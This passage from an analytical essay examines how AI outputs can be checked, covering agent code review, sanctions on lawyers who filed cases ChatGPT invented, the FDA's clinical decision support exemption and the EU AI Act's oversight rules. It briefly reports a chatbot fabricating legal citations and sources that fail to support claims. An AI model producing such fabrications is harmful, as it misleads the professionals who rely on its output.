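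### Software, law and medicine

Software companies want both changes they can review and agents that run longer unattended, and they can get both more easily than most organisations. Compilers and automatic tests catch many errors within minutes at little cost. Only one of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let its agent explore without a fixed sequence of tasks, and it did so in a sandbox with rigorous tests. Code that passes its tests can still contain silent defects, as the programmers in Dissanayake's experiment found, so someone may still need to read it.

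Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Claude Code and promotes it as a way to leave the agent running for hours. If customers of such tools submit 25% more code changes, as Anthropic reports for its business users, and total review time stays the same, each change gets 20% less of it. Longer runs could therefore increase demand for changes that are small, explained and easy to test. Companies could equally respond by handing the review to another model.

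Lawyers have a more personal reason to check AI output, because they can be penalised for what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm for signing and standing by a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The company that made the chatbot was not penalised. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) likewise makes lawyers responsible for verification, with the amount required depending on the tool and the task.

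A penalty of this size makes checking worthwhile even when errors are very rare. If looking up a case costs $5 and exposes 95% of invented ones, and an invented case that slips through costs $5,000, looking up every case is worthwhile as long as at least about one in a thousand is invented. Embarrassment and lost clients would lower that threshold further. Law firms therefore have good reason to prefer tools that link each case to its text.

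But courts punish lawyers most for citing cases that don't exist, which is the easiest error to detect. A judge can check in minutes whether a case exists. Whether a real case supports the point is often arguable, and a lawyer who overstates one is more likely to lose the argument than be fined. A research tool that guaranteed real cases could relieve its users' greatest fear and still leave them with citations that don't support their claims, which the audits suggest is now the more common error.

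Medicine has fewer public embarrassments of this kind, and errors can take longer to surface. Clinical tools such as OpenEvidence let doctors look at the source, and in the United States sellers also have a regulatory reason to let doctors check.

### When checkability exempts a product

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device, so the maker may need clearance or approval before selling it. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the FDA issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets this exemption.

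To qualify, software must meet four criteria, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, gives in full:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
- It works with medical information such as a patient's diagnosis, lab results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision with recommendations, and does not replace or direct their judgement.
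- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion gives sellers a financial reason to make their products checkable, because a product that isn't checkable remains a device. This is the clearest example here of a missing property costing the seller money, a cost that the law created.

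The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe in plain language how the method works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. Users should be told what the sources are and have access to them, with a date or version for a clinical guideline. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and point out what is unknown, such as a missing or corrupted value. Makers may meet the criterion in other ways if these also allow independent review.

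The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A citation is of little use to someone who has no time to open it. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias. A tool that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events might avoid the device requirements, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours would not. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

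The exemption sets no minimum accuracy. It relies on the professional to judge whether the validation results are good enough and to catch the remaining errors, which is reasonable if checking works. But if professionals missed errors as often as in the X-ray readings that Huang and colleagues analysed, the exemption would release software from review because of a safeguard that barely worked. The criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to enable, and the FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability tests, so a maker could provide excellent sources that busy doctors never open.

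Under the other criteria, checkability does not exempt all software from FDA regulation. Software that reads an X-ray remains a device however well it explains its results. So does software that advises patients, who would usually find it harder than a doctor to judge the basis of a recommendation.

### The EU's requirements for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires every "high-risk" system to be both accurate and open to oversight, and doesn't exempt a system because people can check it. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas covered, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. A system that puts contract dates in a company's calendar would probably fall outside these categories.

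The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state the expected level of accuracy, how the provider measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Knowing those circumstances could be more useful to a checker than the accuracy figure. If the contract system were covered, its provider might have to disclose that it does badly on amended contracts, and the analyst would then know which contracts to open.

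Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, since people who know that an AI's confidence is misleading may also start rejecting its good advice.

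The article does not specify what share of a system's errors overseers must catch. A provider could argue that it complies by supplying a stop button, clear documentation and a warning about automation bias. A regulator could reply that people cannot "effectively" oversee a system if they miss most of its errors, and ask for a test with planted errors. The text allows both readings, and the duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate".

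Its strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. As with two automated judges, the second check adds little if the same lookalikes fool both people. Member states and the EU can waive the rule for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate, though a false match in these areas could do great harm.

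The European Commission's *Article 15* covers success rates most directly. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The article gives no number, and the right level presumably depends on the use. Under the article, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and other aspects of performance.

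The table compares the two sets of rules on the five properties.

| Property | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | FDA guidance, exempt software |
|---|---|---|
| Task success rate | An appropriate level, declared in the instructions | No minimum, but a description of validation results |
| Expressed uncertainty | No required score for each output | Known and unknown facts about the patient, but no required probability |
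| Citation support | No specific requirement | Sources identified and available to the professional |
| Reasoning | Output that users can interpret, and a description of any features that help explain it | A plain account of the method, and ideally of how it applied to this patient |
| Abstention | No specific duty to decline, though users must be able to disregard the output | Warnings about missing or unexpected data, but no duty to withhold a recommendation |

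Neither set of rules requires calibration by name. A provider could offer a confidence score to help users interpret an output, but it could also try to comply by offering an explanation or a description of typical errors instead. The choice matters because explanations have often raised trust in wrong answers.

These EU duties do not yet apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In July, an amending law postponed the stand-alone rules from August 2026. Until the duties take effect, a European bank that wants a credit-scoring system with these properties has to ask for them in its contract, unless another law already requires them.

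### What developers advertise

Sellers can show some properties much more easily than others. Fin is marketed as the highest-performing agent in customer service, giving better answers and resolving more complex queries than any rival. Its advertised features include simulations, monitors, custom scorecards and regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work. An add-on from $99 a month includes incident detection.

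These features mainly help people oversee the system as a whole. A manager can use them to notice that the system is handling refund questions badly, but only after some customers have had bad answers. The published list doesn't include a confidence score for individual answers or a measure of how often handoffs are justified. The product may have them, but the seller doesn't present them as reasons to buy.

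Links to sources are now common in general-purpose AI products, such as Google's AI Overviews. A buyer can see the links in a demonstration but needs an audit to find out how many of the sources support the claims. Links can therefore spread to more products even if the sources don't support the claims.

Developers also tend to publish tables of benchmark scores when they launch models. Most popular tests give a model no credit for saying it doesn't know, so tables built from them show little beyond how often the model succeeds.

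A buyer could make these properties easier to sell by asking every bidder for the same few figures. The analyst's employer could test each bidder's system on 200 of the company's own contracts with known end dates, including some with missing amendments. It would record how many dates were right, how well the confidence scores picked out the wrong ones, how many quoted clauses supported their dates, and how many errors the analyst caught per hour. The trial would take some of her time, and the company would have to pay to establish the correct dates. Without the trial, the company could compare only the sellers' success rates, and would probably buy the system with the highest one.
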